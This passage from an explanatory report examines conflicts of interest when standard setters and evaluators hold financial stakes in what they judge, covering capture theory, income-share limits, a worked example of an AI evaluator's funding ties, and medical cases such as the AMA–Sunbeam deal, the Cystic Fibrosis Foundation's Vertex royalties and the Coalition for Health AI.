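# Conflicts of interest when standard setters invest in the technology they govern

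## What standard setters do and why some invest in what they govern

A standard is a shared set of criteria for a product, a practice or an organisation. Standards specify how much of a toxin milk may contain, how much load cement must bear and which plug fits which socket. The bodies that write them, called standard setters, include government agencies, national institutes, trade associations, professional societies and charities. Governments write some standards into law, and companies follow many others voluntarily, usually because their customers expect it.

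Some standard setters also have a financial interest in what they govern. The American Medical Association once agreed to lend its name to a manufacturer's products in return for royalties, and UL, an American safety-standards organisation, owns shares in a company that tests products. Such arrangements may do some good, but they also give the standard setter a reason to want a particular result.

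### Four jobs, in one organisation or several

Milk can contain aflatoxin, a poison from mould that shoppers cannot see or taste. Before they can rely on a safety mark on the carton, four jobs must be done. A standard setter decides how much aflatoxin is too much and how to measure it. An evaluator, here a laboratory, tests samples and reports the results. A certifier declares that the milk meets the standard. An accreditor confirms that the laboratory and the certifier are competent, which the World Bank's *Reaching the Full Potential of Standards with Quality Infrastructure* (2025) calls "checking those who check". "Oversight body" here means an organisation that does any of these jobs.

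The World Bank instead treats testing and certifying as one function, called conformity assessment. It also adds metrology, the science of measurement, because a laboratory's aflatoxin readings mean little unless its instruments agree with a national reference.

The four jobs can be split among four organisations, or one organisation can do several of them. Before Türkiye entered a customs union with the European Union in 1995, it relied on some 1,500 mandatory standards, and for many of them the Turkish Standards Institution itself had to inspect, test and certify a product before anyone could sell it. Türkiye has since moved most of that work to accredited and mostly private bodies. The national standards body of the Kyrgyz Republic once certified products against more than 23,000 mandatory standards. In the early 2000s the country opened testing and certification to competition and introduced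 accreditation. The combination still occurs in the private sector, where an industry group may write a sustainability standard and also certify its own members against it.

It sometimes makes sense for one body to both set standards and test for compliance. A poor country may have no private market for testing, so the World Bank recommends that public institutions provide it at first, at least where the stakes are high. But a body that sells certification against its own standard earns money from that standard, and so has less reason to admit that it is a bad one.

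### Conflict of interest

In 1993, the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the most widely used account of conflict of interest, which separates primary interests from secondary ones. A US Institute of Medicine committee built on his work in 2009. Its *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, from the National Academies, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one.

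The primary interest is the purpose of the job. For a doctor it is the patient's welfare, and for a standard setter it is a set of criteria that serves the people who rely on them. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules focus on money because people can count and compare it, and not because the committee thought it more corrupting than ambition.

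A "tie" is any link that gives an oversight body or its people something to gain or lose from a firm they judge. A "stake" is a tie whose value rises and falls with the firm's success, such as shares, options or royalties. A laboratory that charges a dairy a flat fee for each test has a tie to the dairy, and if it also owns a tenth of the dairy, it has a stake. The National Academies committee illustrated how strong this kind of interest can be with shares in a small biotechnology company, which may rise sharply in value or become worthless depending on the results of a single clinical trial.

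People told they have a conflict of interest often take offence and reply that money would never sway them. They may well be right. The committee answered that the finding concerns their situation rather than their character. The conflict exists whether or not the money affects them, because outsiders cannot reliably tell, and a serious attempt to establish their motives would be slow and intrusive.

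The reply "judge my decision, not my finances" is better but also fails, because most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and the few experts who can may manage it only after the damage has occurred. Many decisions are also close calls, so acceptance depends on whether people trust the decision-maker. For example, several aflatoxin limits might be defensible, and a shopper cannot tell whether the committee chose one to protect health or to benefit a dairy.

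ISO's *Conflict of interest in organizations* (2025), guidance from the International Organization for Standardization that bears the number ISO 37009, takes a similarly calm view. It notes that a conflict "is not in itself a problem", provided that the organisation identifies it, assesses it, resolves it and keeps watch on it. The guidance distinguishes three kinds:

- An actual conflict exists when someone has an interest that can interfere with their impartiality. A member of the milk committee owns shares in a dairy whose product the committee is judging.
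- An apparent conflict exists when outsiders could reasonably suspect such interference but would be wrong. The member's cousin drives a lorry for the dairy, and the two have not spoken in years.
- A potential conflict could become an actual one if nobody acts. The member owns shares in a dairy that plans to apply next year.

ISO also recognises that an interest can belong to a whole organisation or a department. This matters for standard setters that invest, because if the body itself owns the dairy shares, sending one member out of the room does not remove the conflict.

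The Institute of Medicine committee had rejected the split between actual and perceived conflicts sixteen years earlier. It feared that people would take "actual" to mean that someone had already acted improperly, for example by taking kickbacks, which is a separate offence. It also feared that a loose notion of appearances would let badly informed people accuse blameless ones. The first objection applies less to ISO's wording, which requires only that an interest *can* interfere for a conflict to be actual. The apparent category is harder to defend. Using it requires someone to establish that the interest does not interfere, which is close to the inquiry into motives that the committee thought outsiders could not carry out. A cautious body would treat an apparent conflict as actual until someone independent had reviewed it. The potential category is useful because shares in a company with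 nothing yet under review become an actual conflict on the day the company applies.

The lawyer Rodwin argued in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018) that the law already had a clear concept of conflict of interest, which Thompson and the Institute of Medicine blurred. In law, a person has a conflict when they have a duty to serve someone or perform a role, and also have incentives or rival loyalties that encourage them to breach that duty. Rodwin worried that other writers had used the newer definition to include "intellectual conflicts", such as a scientist's attachment to a theory, until every source of bias counted and the concept stopped being useful. The disagreement hardly matters for financial stakes, because a standard setter with shares in a firm it judges has a conflict under either definition.

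The legal remedies Rodwin describes are harder to apply to standard setters. Courts sometimes let a person with a conflict continue when the activity is valuable, but the person must disclose the conflict fully and the party they serve must consent. A client can consent to a lawyer's divided loyalties, but a body that sets standards for milk can't ask everyone who drinks it for consent.

### Capture

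Capture is an actual, steady shift of oversight away from the public interest and towards the industry, whereas a conflict of interest is a risk. The idea of capture owes most to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

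Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation, and that it is designed and run mainly for their benefit. That benefit is often protection from new competitors. An industry with political power could ask for cash, but new firms would enter to share it, so a barrier to entry is worth more. His examples included the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

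He also ran a statistical test using the weight limits that every American state set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. If economic interests shaped the rules, limits should have been tighter where rail journeys were short and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. He found roughly that pattern. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

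Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought Stigler's method of deducing a regulation's true purpose from its effects was far too easy. Every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some, and an industry may gain by accident, by error or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. They were equally critical of a favourite piece of historical evidence, an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney predicted that the Interstate Commerce Commission would come to see things the railways' way. The letter records what one man with a stake in the matter expected and is no evidence of what the commission later did.

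They asked for three things before anyone declares capture:

- an account of the public interest in the case, specific enough that critics could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss accepted that requiring intent would make them miss some real cases of capture, but they judged over-diagnosis to be the more common mistake. They also distinguished two degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves them positive. They expected weak capture to be fairly widespread. If so, evidence of industry influence is usually a reason to repair an oversight body rather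 than abolish it.

Carpenter and Moss's test suits government agencies under outside pressure better than standard setters with a stake in what they govern. Suppose a standard setter buys shares in a young company on its own initiative and then, perhaps without noticing, drifts towards criteria that the company's product happens to meet. This benefits the company and harms the public, but it is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition because the company has done nothing. Conflict of interest is therefore the more useful concept for bodies that invest, since it draws attention to the shares before anything has gone wrong and does not require anyone to be at fault.

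### Why invest, and what a stake can distort

The best argument for investing is that some technologies would serve the public but attract little private money, and a body that knows the field may spot the gap before anyone else. The World Bank describes a similar problem in testing itself. Where few customers demand quality, nobody pays for laboratories, and without laboratories the demand cannot grow, so somebody has to fund them first. Medicine offers some support too. The National Academies committee credited ties between doctors and companies with important benefits, especially new tests and treatments. In exceptional cases, it was even willing to let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial, because safe use of the product might depend on what that scientist knows.

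Another motive for investing is income. A standard setter funded by membership dues may depend on the firms it governs, and money from investments or services reduces that dependence. But the standard setter can also come to depend on the new income. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) concluded that lower-income countries rely too heavily on revenue from checking conformity with standards.

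Another reason standard setters invest is to learn. People who build or run a technology find out where the written criteria are vague, out of date or impossible to meet. Companies already use their in-house laboratories this way, for research as well as quality control.

These three arguments are not equally good reasons for a standard setter to own part of a firm it judges. It can also earn income from a broad investment fund that excludes the firms it governs, and its staff can learn from pilot projects or a laboratory of their own. Only neglect is a reason to put money into the technology itself, and even then a grant is less of a temptation than shares, because a grant does not grow when the product sells.

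Despite these benefits, a financial stake can distort a standard setter's work, beginning with what goes into the standard. Nyman and Begazo's *Standards and Competition*, a background paper for the World Bank's 2025 report, cites Nigeria, where excessively high cement standards shut out competitors of Dangote, the country's largest producer. It also describes car standards that prescribe a particular technology for monitoring tyre pressure when they could have specified the result. The OECD's *Standard Setting* (2011), the record of a discussion among competition authorities, explains a subtler problem, the "patent ambush", in which a firm promotes a technology to a standards committee without disclosing its patent or pending application. After the committee adopts the technology and other companies have spent so much on it that they can no longer afford to switch, the firm reveals the patent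 and demands payment. The committee is a victim of the ambush, but a standard setter with its own share of the royalties would have a reason to cooperate.

A stake can also affect how strictly people apply the standard, which is probably harder to detect than bias in the published criteria because few people can watch the testing. A certifier may hold two dairies to the same aflatoxin limit but treat them differently over which samples count, who may retest and how long the certificate takes. The National Academies committee made the same point about clinical trials, where the lead researcher makes innumerable and often hidden decisions about which patients to admit, which side effects to blame on the treatment and which statistics to run. The problem is worse when few firms can certify against a given standard. Often only one or two can, and the OECD warned that this gives them market power.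 A sole certifier with shares in one applicant could hurt the other applicants by delaying their certificates.

The remaining danger is the exclusion of rivals, which Stigler put at the centre of his theory. In South Africa, a standards organisation let a subcommittee of the three largest incumbents write the standard for devices that track stolen vehicles. The subcommittee made past performance the test, which a new company by definition could not pass. The OECD thought that a committee that included newcomers or consumers would probably have judged the technology instead. The organisation did not need to own shares for this to happen, because it left the decision to people who did. A standard setter with its own stake would have the same motive as the incumbents in every committee it runs.

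Exclusion alone does not prove bad faith. Greece's strict standards for the pipes that bring natural gas into homes also restricted output, but safety concerns justified them. To an outsider, the Greek and South African rules look similar. If the Greek standard setter had owned shares in one of the remaining pipe makers, its safety case would have been just as sound, but far fewer people would have had reason to believe it.

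## How to list a body's ties and judge their size

An inventory of ties should start from the decisions a body makes, because money creates a conflict only when it comes from someone those decisions can help or hurt. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down each decision the body makes. An AI evaluator, for example, decides which models to test, which tests to run, how long to spend on them, what result would count as dangerous and how much to publish.
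2. For each decision, name who gains and who loses. The developer comes first, but its investors, rivals and suppliers belong on the list too.
3. For each name, record every tie to the body, its staff, its board and its funders, with the amount, the dates and the direction in which the tie pushes.

The second step turns up ties that are easy to miss in the accounts. Suppose an evaluator owns shares in a company that sells monitoring software to AI developers. The evaluator has a reason to be harsh, because a finding that developers monitor their models badly would help the company's sales. The accounts would show the shares like any other investment.

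The US Code of Federal Regulations (2021) provides a ready-made checklist of conflicts for credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. It lists nine specific conflicts and a tenth category for any other material conflict. An obvious one is payment from the company whose bonds the agency rates. A less obvious one is subscription income from investors who own those bonds and would profit from a better rating. A donor who funds an AI evaluator and owns shares in an AI developer is in much the same position as those investors.

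### What to record and where to find it

| Tie | Which way it usually pushes | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and options | Towards findings that raise the firm's value; options gain from a large rise and can lose only what they cost | Annual reports, company registers |
| Royalties | Towards approving the product, and towards criteria that require it | Licence agreements, notes to the accounts |
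| Fees | Towards keeping the client | Annual reports, contracts; system cards for who did the work |
| Grants | Towards what the funder hopes to hear | Funders' grant databases, tax filings |
| Free access or computing | Towards staying on good terms with the supplier | System cards, the body's funding page |
| Staff holdings | As for shares, but the gain goes to the person judging | Staff declarations, which are usually private |
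| Job prospects | Towards pleasing a likely employer | Staff biographies for past moves; only staff can report current talks |
| Donors' own holdings | Towards the donor's investments, if the donor has any influence | Foundations' tax filings, company registers |

A tie to a developer can bias a report towards alarm as well as towards mildness. Leicht pointed out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming findings about a model's capabilities may suit its developer. Evidence that a model can plan and scheme supports a company's claim to be approaching human-level AI, and evidence that it is dangerous in cybersecurity shows that it is skilled in that field. The same developer would presumably resent a report that its safeguards had failed. The list therefore needs to record the direction of a tie's likely bias separately for each decision.

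Free access is easy to leave out of a list of ties because no money changes hands. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, has accepted no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which those companies meter model use). According to *Our norms*, the evaluator Apollo Research instead generally asks the companies it works for to pay a market rate, and refuses any other grants or investment from them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all outside assessors compensation, as cash or free model use, and never makes it depend on the results.

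The inventory can list free use of a public model at the price the evaluator would otherwise have paid. Early access to an unreleased model is much harder to value, because it is not on general sale and the evaluator may be unable to do the work without it.

The public record has large gaps. US charities file tax returns that show their total income, but the public copies usually omit donors' names. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* encountered this problem with Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory whose reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The filing did not show who had stopped giving. Part of the answer was in the grants database of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which showed about $25 million in past grants to Redwood. Britain's company register names the shareholders of private companies, but American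 states generally do not collect those names.

Contract terms are even harder to see. The sample clauses that OpenAI published make the terms of the agreement confidential, and those terms would normally include the fee. An evaluator under such a contract might need the developer's permission to complete its own list of ties. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public can rarely see the terms on which developers give outsiders deeper access, and called for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships.

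Epoch AI's voluntary list, *Our funding*, gives enough detail to judge the size of some of its ties but not others. Epoch AI is a research non-profit that builds tests for AI models. It publishes the date and amount of almost every donation of $70,000 or more, so anyone can add them up and find that about $48 million of the $50 million came from Coefficient Giving. For its work with companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it gives the year and the subject but no sums, so outsiders can't calculate OpenAI's share of its income. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, but doesn't name the companies or give the amount.

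If a public page does not list a tie, that is only weak evidence that the tie does not exist. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR sorts information, including details of its funding and its relationships with AI companies, into six levels of confidentiality. METR has good reasons to keep some of this private, and it promises to disclose any unresolved conflict in its assessments of companies. But outsiders have to trust that the public list of its ties is complete.

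*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, tried to inventory the whole field from public documents. The researchers started with 75 system cards, in which developers describe a model and how they tested it. They matched every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers had tested their own models in 68% of the 519 evaluations mapped. Other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators worked with different developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to test. A small group of charitable, corporate and government funders supplied much of the rest of the money, and funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would explain.

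These figures cover only what developers, evaluators and funders chose to disclose. The map omits any outside test that a developer left out of its system card and any fee that both sides kept secret, so more evaluators may have developer money than the figures show. The 68% is a share of tests, so a quick benchmark counts as much as a month of probing. Concentrated funding shows that evaluators depend on a few sources, but not that any funder changed a result.

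### Share of income

The simplest measure of a tie's size is the share of a body's income that comes from one source. Auditors face detailed limits on this share because the companies they check also pay them. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets the limits. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) sets the international code, and the current version dates from its *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021). Both sets of rules are stricter for "public interest entities", such as listed companies and banks, because so many outsiders rely on their accounts.

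| Who is judging whom | Share of income from one client | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| UK auditor, public-interest or listed client | Regularly 5% to 10% | Tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards |
| | Regularly above 10% | Resign or do not stand again |
| UK auditor, other client | Regularly 10% to 15% | Tell the client's board and get an outside review |
| | Regularly above 15% | Resign or do not stand again |
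| International code, public-interest client | Above 15% for two years | Consider an outside review before signing; normally step down after five years |
| International code, other client | Above 30% for five years | Consider an outside review |
| US credit-rating agency | 10% or more in the last financial year | Issue no rating that the client has asked for |

The percentages mean little without rules for counting. The British standard does not define "regularly", but ICAEW's *Fee dependency limits*, guidance from a British accountants' institute, suggests treating three years above the limit as regular. New audit firms get up to two years' relief from the 15% limit if an outsider reviews the work. Averaging over several years also makes sense for charities, because in a year like Redwood's 2024 a single small contract could supply most of the income.

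Since the 2024 revision of the British standard, auditors have had to add together the fees from all companies with the same owner, even if the companies do not form a group. Penny explained in *Elevating ethical standards* that an owner who dislikes one audit opinion could dismiss the auditor from every company at once. An AI evaluator should likewise add up the money from a developer, its subsidiaries and any foundation it controls.

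The total for the whole organisation can also hide a single team's or office's dependence on one funder. IESBA treats it as a separate threat when one client supplies a large part of a single partner's or office's revenue. If a developer provides 5% of an evaluator's income but pays for its whole biology team, that team has a serious tie.

These limits are conventions, and rule-makers facing the same problem have chosen figures from 10% to 30%. Exceeding one is a useful warning that a body may be afraid to lose a client, but many AI evaluators will find the limits hard to meet. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes many evaluators as relatively small, and so vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. The international code makes some allowance for markets with few firms. An auditor may stay beyond five years if, for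 instance, no other firm could do the job, but only if a regulator or professional body agrees and there is an outside review each year.

### What a favourable finding is worth

Percentage of income is a poor measure for shares, options or royalties, because the holder is influenced by the prospect of a gain rather than the risk of losing a client. A better measure is how much richer the holder would be after a favourable finding than after an unfavourable one. For shares, this is the value of the holding multiplied by the likely percentage difference in price. For a fee, it is the yearly fee multiplied by the number of years at stake and by the change in the chance of renewal. If the fee depends on the result, all of it is at stake. Both the British and the international rules forbid auditors to accept such fees for an audit.

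How much a financial gain matters depends on the holder's means. A gain of $25,000 is trivial to a large foundation but may be a lot of money to one of its researchers.

### An invented evaluator

Consider an evaluator with a cash income of $20 million a year, which is about to report on whether developer A's new model is safe to release. A and its shareholders gain if the report is favourable, while A's rivals may lose. The inventory shows these ties:

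- A pays the evaluator $3 million a year in fees.
- A foundation gives it $8 million a year and keeps a fifth of its endowment in A's shares.
- A provides free use of its models, worth $1 million a year.
- The evaluator owns 2% of a $200 million start-up that sells to A.
- Two lead evaluators each own $500,000 of A's shares.

The remaining $9 million of income has no link to A. There are three ways to state A's share:

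| What counts as a tie | Sum, in $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from A | 3 ÷ 20 | 15% |
| Cash and free use from A | (3 + 1) ÷ (20 + 1) | 19% |
| Cash and free use from A, plus the foundation's grant | (3 + 1 + 8) ÷ (20 + 1) | 57% |

The free use belongs in both the numerator and the denominator, because it is part of what A gives and part of what the evaluator receives.

The 15% figure is the most suitable one to compare with limits in other professions, which also count payments for services. It is above the 10% limit for rating agencies and for British auditors of listed companies, and equal to the 15% limit for other British audits. But it understates the evaluator's dependence on A by the British method, which divides by fee income and so would exclude the foundation's grant. On that basis, A supplies $3 million out of at most $12 million, or at least 25%.

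The 19% figure is better for planning because it shows how much support the body would lose if A withdrew. It is also the fairer figure to publish as A's own contribution. An evaluator that accepted free model use but no fees would report 0% on the cash count, which would be accurate but misleading.

The 57% figure measures how much support comes from A or from a funder that benefits when A does well. It is a sound basis for deciding whether the evaluator needs other donors. Saying that A provides 57% of the income would be wrong, because the foundation makes its own decisions and may have no interest in what the evaluator publishes. The foundation's stake in A could still be large. If its endowment is $1 billion, a 5% rise in A's shares adds $10 million, more than the whole grant.

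The foundation could withdraw all $8 million if it disliked a report. Counting only a fifth of the grant, to match the fifth of the endowment held in A's shares, gives 27%, but this reflects only the risk that A's shares fall. If they halved, the endowment would shrink by a tenth, and a matching cut in the grant would cost the evaluator only $800,000.

The three percentages leave out the start-up holding and the staff's shares. These are assets and can't meaningfully be added to a year's income, so each needs its own line. The start-up holding is worth $4 million, so if losing A as a customer would halve the start-up's value, the evaluator has $2 million at risk. The fee needs a similar estimate. If a damning report made A 30 percentage points less likely to renew for another year, writing it would cost the evaluator an expected $900,000.

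For each lead evaluator, a 5% rise in A's shares is worth $25,000, more than a month's pay on a salary of $250,000. If a favourable report would raise the price by 5% and an unfavourable one would lower it by 5%, the difference is $50,000. Nobody can know in advance whether the report will move the price that much, or at all. The sum is tiny next to the evaluator's $20 million and would come last in an inventory ranked by share of income, but it would go directly to the people who write the findings. The Code of Federal Regulations bars US credit-rating agencies from rating a company if an analyst who helped decide the rating directly owns any of its shares, however few.

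## Medical bodies that endorse, fund or own products they help govern

In medicine, a doctors' association, a patients' charity and a coalition of hospitals and technology companies have all had a financial interest in products they help to govern, with very different outcomes. The questions to ask of each are what power it had, what it stood to gain, what safeguard existed and what happened.

### The American Medical Association and Sunbeam

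In August 1997 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, agreed to put its seal on home health products from Sunbeam, a company better known for toasters and food mixers. The AMA had no legal power over thermometers or heating pads, but because of its reputation, a shopper who saw the seal would naturally assume that doctors had checked the product.

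Time's *AMA May Kill Endorsement Deal* reported that the AMA had never tested Sunbeam's goods. The contract was to run for five years and gave the AMA a share of the proceeds, according to Time's *The AMA Seal of Approval*. Time's *DOCTORS' DILEMMA* explained that this share could have come to millions of dollars a year, which the AMA wanted for campaigns against smoking and violence. The motive was respectable, but the AMA's income from the deal depended on sales of products it was endorsing.

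The contract was also exclusive and covered nine products. Critics quoted in PR News' *The News Monitor* complained that it shut out companies that made better ones. Exclusivity would have made the seal nearly worthless even if the AMA had run tests, because the AMA could not have put the seal on a rival's blood-pressure monitor that it found to be more accurate.

The AMA's board and certain committees were supposed to review such projects, but the AMA announced this deal with a national brand before they had approved it. Nancy Dickey, the president-elect, said they had never authorised it. In September 1997, California Healthline's *AMA* reported that she was still trying to find out whether staff had made a mistake, misunderstood the procedure or deliberately bypassed it.

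The AMA backed out within weeks. Its board chairman and its executive vice-president, John Seward, called the approval "an error" and apologised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AMA Pulling the Plug on Deal With Sunbeam*. The trustees considered supplying health leaflets for the packaging and charging manufacturers only for writing and printing them, which would have kept the public information and removed the royalties. But Sunbeam had a signed contract, and it sued on 8 September, the day it received a letter confirming that the AMA would not honour it, according to CNN's *Sunbeam sues AMA* (1997).

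Sunbeam asked the American Medical Association (AMA) for $20 million. Seward resigned, the fifth senior executive to leave over the endorsement deal, according to Clinica's *American Medical Association (AMA) executive resigns over product endorsement deal*. The AMA settled in 1998 for about $10 million, nearly six times its $1.7 million operating loss for the previous year. By then its governing assembly had adopted 12 principles meant to prevent a repeat, according to a later California Healthline bulletin, also titled *AMA*.

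The AMA withdrew too quickly for the seal to mislead many patients, so most of the damage was to the association itself. The AMA could have foreseen this, because some years earlier the American Heart Association had launched a more ambitious endorsement scheme and then scrapped it as too controversial.

### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Vertex

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had a much larger stake than the AMA, and it helped produce a far better product. Cystic fibrosis is a deadly inherited disease in which sticky mucus builds up in the lungs and other organs. In 1998 the foundation, an American charity, approached a company that later became part of Vertex Pharmaceuticals about developing drugs. It went on to give Vertex "more than $100 million", according to Medical Xpress' *Foundation sells $3.3B in Vertex drug royalties* (2014), or $150 million, according to Scientific American's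 *Cystic Fibrosis Charity Sells Drug Rights to Pharma for $3.3 Billion*. This approach, called venture philanthropy, uses charitable money to reduce the risk of developing a drug that a company might otherwise not pursue. In return for the funding, the foundation's affiliate received a percentage of net sales as royalties.

The foundation also has considerable authority over treatment. It accredits the specialist clinics where most Americans with the disease receive care, and it publishes guidelines for the doctors who work there. In 2012 US regulators approved Kalydeco, the first Vertex drug from the partnership. The following year the foundation's guidelines recommended it for patients aged six and over with the mutation it was designed for, while the foundation's affiliate was earning money on every sale.

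There is little reason to think the advice was wrong. In the main trial, patients who took Kalydeco finished with lung function about ten percentage points better than those on a placebo, a large effect for this disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had no share in the royalties, had already reviewed the evidence. A panel without a financial interest would very probably have recommended the drug too.

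Vertex charged about $294,000 a year per patient, and a group of specialists in the disease wrote to the company to object. The foundation did not set the price, but it earned more when the price was higher. At an illustrative royalty of 8%, each patient would have brought in about $23,500 a year, and halving the price would have halved that income. A patients' charity would normally be among the strongest advocates for cheaper drugs, but the royalties gave this one a reason not to campaign for a lower price.

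In November 2014 the foundation sold the royalties to Royalty Pharma, an investment company, for $3.3 billion in cash. Royalty Pharma (2014) called it the largest purchase of its kind ever completed. The foundation received 22 times what it had given Vertex, using the higher estimate of that funding. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (2014) said the proceeds would pay for more research, care and patient programmes.

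The foundation kept a right to half of the royalties on any Vertex cystic fibrosis sales above $5.8 billion in a calendar year, so the sale was not the complete divestment it appeared to be. Royalty Pharma disclosed this when it later bought out the right. If sales had reached $6.8 billion and the royalty on the extra billion had been 10%, the foundation would have received $50 million. The right paid nothing below the threshold and more with every sale above it, so the foundation still stood to gain from high prices. Vertex's sales passed $4 billion in 2019 and were rising fast. Royalty Pharma paid $575 million to end the arrangement in 2020, according to ChemDiv's *Royalty Pharma tops its record-setting $3.3B deal with CF Foundation*.

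The foundation may have had other ties. According to BioCentury's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, Royalty Pharma deal* (2014), it remained eligible for further payments from Vertex after the 2014 sale, and neither side disclosed the size of those payments. Checking whether a body has really divested therefore requires reading the terms of the sale as well as the price.

The best defence of the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation is that the drugs work and might not exist without it. Cystic fibrosis is rare, and in 1998 few companies would have invested in treating its cause. No one can know whether another investor would have stepped in, but the defence is plausible, and for patients it outweighs considerable unease about royalties.

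The benefits of the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's investment in Vertex justify the funding better than they justify the foundation's also writing treatment guidelines. The money reduced Vertex's risk, and would have done so whoever wrote the guidelines. The royalties returned billions of dollars for further research. The foundation could have kept both benefits and asked an outside medical society to decide what its guidelines should say about Vertex's drugs. It would have given up very little by doing so, and doctors would have had one less reason to question the guidelines.

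### The AMA's billing codes and its venture studio

Nearly three decades after Sunbeam, the AMA has a different source of authority over new technology because it owns Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American doctors use to bill insurers. Insurers don't have to pay for a product just because it has a code, but without a suitable code a clinic may struggle to charge for using it at all. The AMA's CPT Editorial Panel maintains the codes. Aguilar (2025) observed in *AMA takes on AI & Omada execs on IPO* that the panel has a huge influence on what doctors are paid for. In June 2025 the panel held a session to hear views on a possible new category of code for artificial intelligence.

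The AMA also invests in the kind of company that might want such a code. The AMA says it put $15 million into Health2047 as founding partner, and Chief Healthcare Executive's *The American Medical Association's Silicon Valley Experiment* reports that it later committed another $27.2 million. Health2047 is a venture studio, so it starts companies as well as funding them. In the AMA's *How this venture firm is making health tech work for physicians*, a Health2047 managing director said that most of the opportunities the firm sees use large language models and other AI. That article counted eight companies in the portfolio, while the AMA's *Health2047* page counts nine spinouts.

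The panel's decisions could be worth a lot to one of these companies. Suppose the AMA held a quarter of a start-up worth $10 million, and a new code raised the start-up's value to $50 million because hospitals could now bill for the product. The AMA would gain $10 million. It would also gain, less obviously, if the panel defined the new AI category to include the start-up's product but not a competitor's. This could happen innocently, because the people who understand AI products well enough to define the category will often have helped to build one.

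The main safeguard is that the CPT panel is independent of the rest of the AMA. The association's commercial side is less separate from the Health2047 studio. The AMA (2023) ran a webinar for entrepreneurs whose presenters included Health2047's chief executive and the head of sales at AMA Health Solutions. The AMA's web page on Health2047 also mentions its programme for giving software developers access to the codes. Helping start-ups use existing codes is very different from helping them obtain new ones, and neither example shows that anyone influenced the panel. But an entrepreneur could easily conclude that the studio is a good way to reach the people who run the codes.

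How serious the conflict is depends on whether a Health2047 company has ever applied for a code, and on what rules keep the studio's staff and money away from the panel. Both are hard to establish from outside, and the AMA may well have strict rules that it does not publicize. It could settle the matter by publishing every code application from a company in which it has a stake, along with the panel's decision. Recusal by individual panel members would not be enough, because the association itself owns the stake.

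### The Coalition for Health AI

The AMA and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation each had a product or portfolio of their own, whereas the stakes in the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) belong mostly to its members. CHAI is a non-profit founded in 2021 to write shared standards for medical AI, and its early members included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the Mayo Clinic. About three-quarters of its nearly 3,000 member organisations come from industry, and 218 are health systems, according to CHAI's *Who we are*. Many members build, sell or buy the products the standards would cover.

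CHAI had no legal power either. Its influence came from its members, because a start-up would find it hard to ignore a standard that the country's best-known hospitals asked for before buying. The government also encouraged CHAI for more than a year. Two senior health officials were non-voting members of its board until July 2024, and the Biden administration promoted its main idea, a national network of about 30 "assurance labs" that would test AI tools before hospitals bought them.

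#### What the members and CHAI stood to gain

The organizations running the labs could have conflicts of interest. John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform, said in 2024 that Mayo already had such a lab and used it to test both commercial algorithms and its own. A lab that does both has a reason to judge its own products more leniently than its competitors'. It would also learn how its competitors' products worked.

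CHAI had financial ties of its own. *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* cites an agreement, obtained by Fierce Healthcare, in which founding health systems, including Mayo, Duke, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million. One start-up also told Fierce Healthcare that some young companies share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. Neither side disclosed the terms. The pledges are ordinary funding, though they come from interested parties, but revenue sharing gives CHAI a stake in the companies' revenue.

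(The reporter on that story took a job at a healthcare AI company while working on it, which the editors disclosed. The company was not a source. The article's account of CHAI's changes of plan rests largely on interviews with CHAI's own chief executive, Brian Anderson, so the new job is not much of a reason to doubt it.)

#### From a promise to a handbook

Anderson's first safeguard was a promise that all testing in the network would be free of conflicts of interest, he said in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI releases draft framework of quality assurance standards for healthcare AI*. According to CHAI, the draft rules for certifying labs only required labs to disclose their conflicts with developers. At a meeting in October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing how labs would make those disclosures and who would pay for the tests.

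The finished rules appeared in 2025. Hill (2025), in *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook*, set out a conflict policy for the companies that CHAI certifies to help test or manage medical AI:

- They must declare possible conflicts in writing before signing a service agreement, and CHAI publishes the disclosures on its website.
- Nobody may receive money that depends on a particular result.
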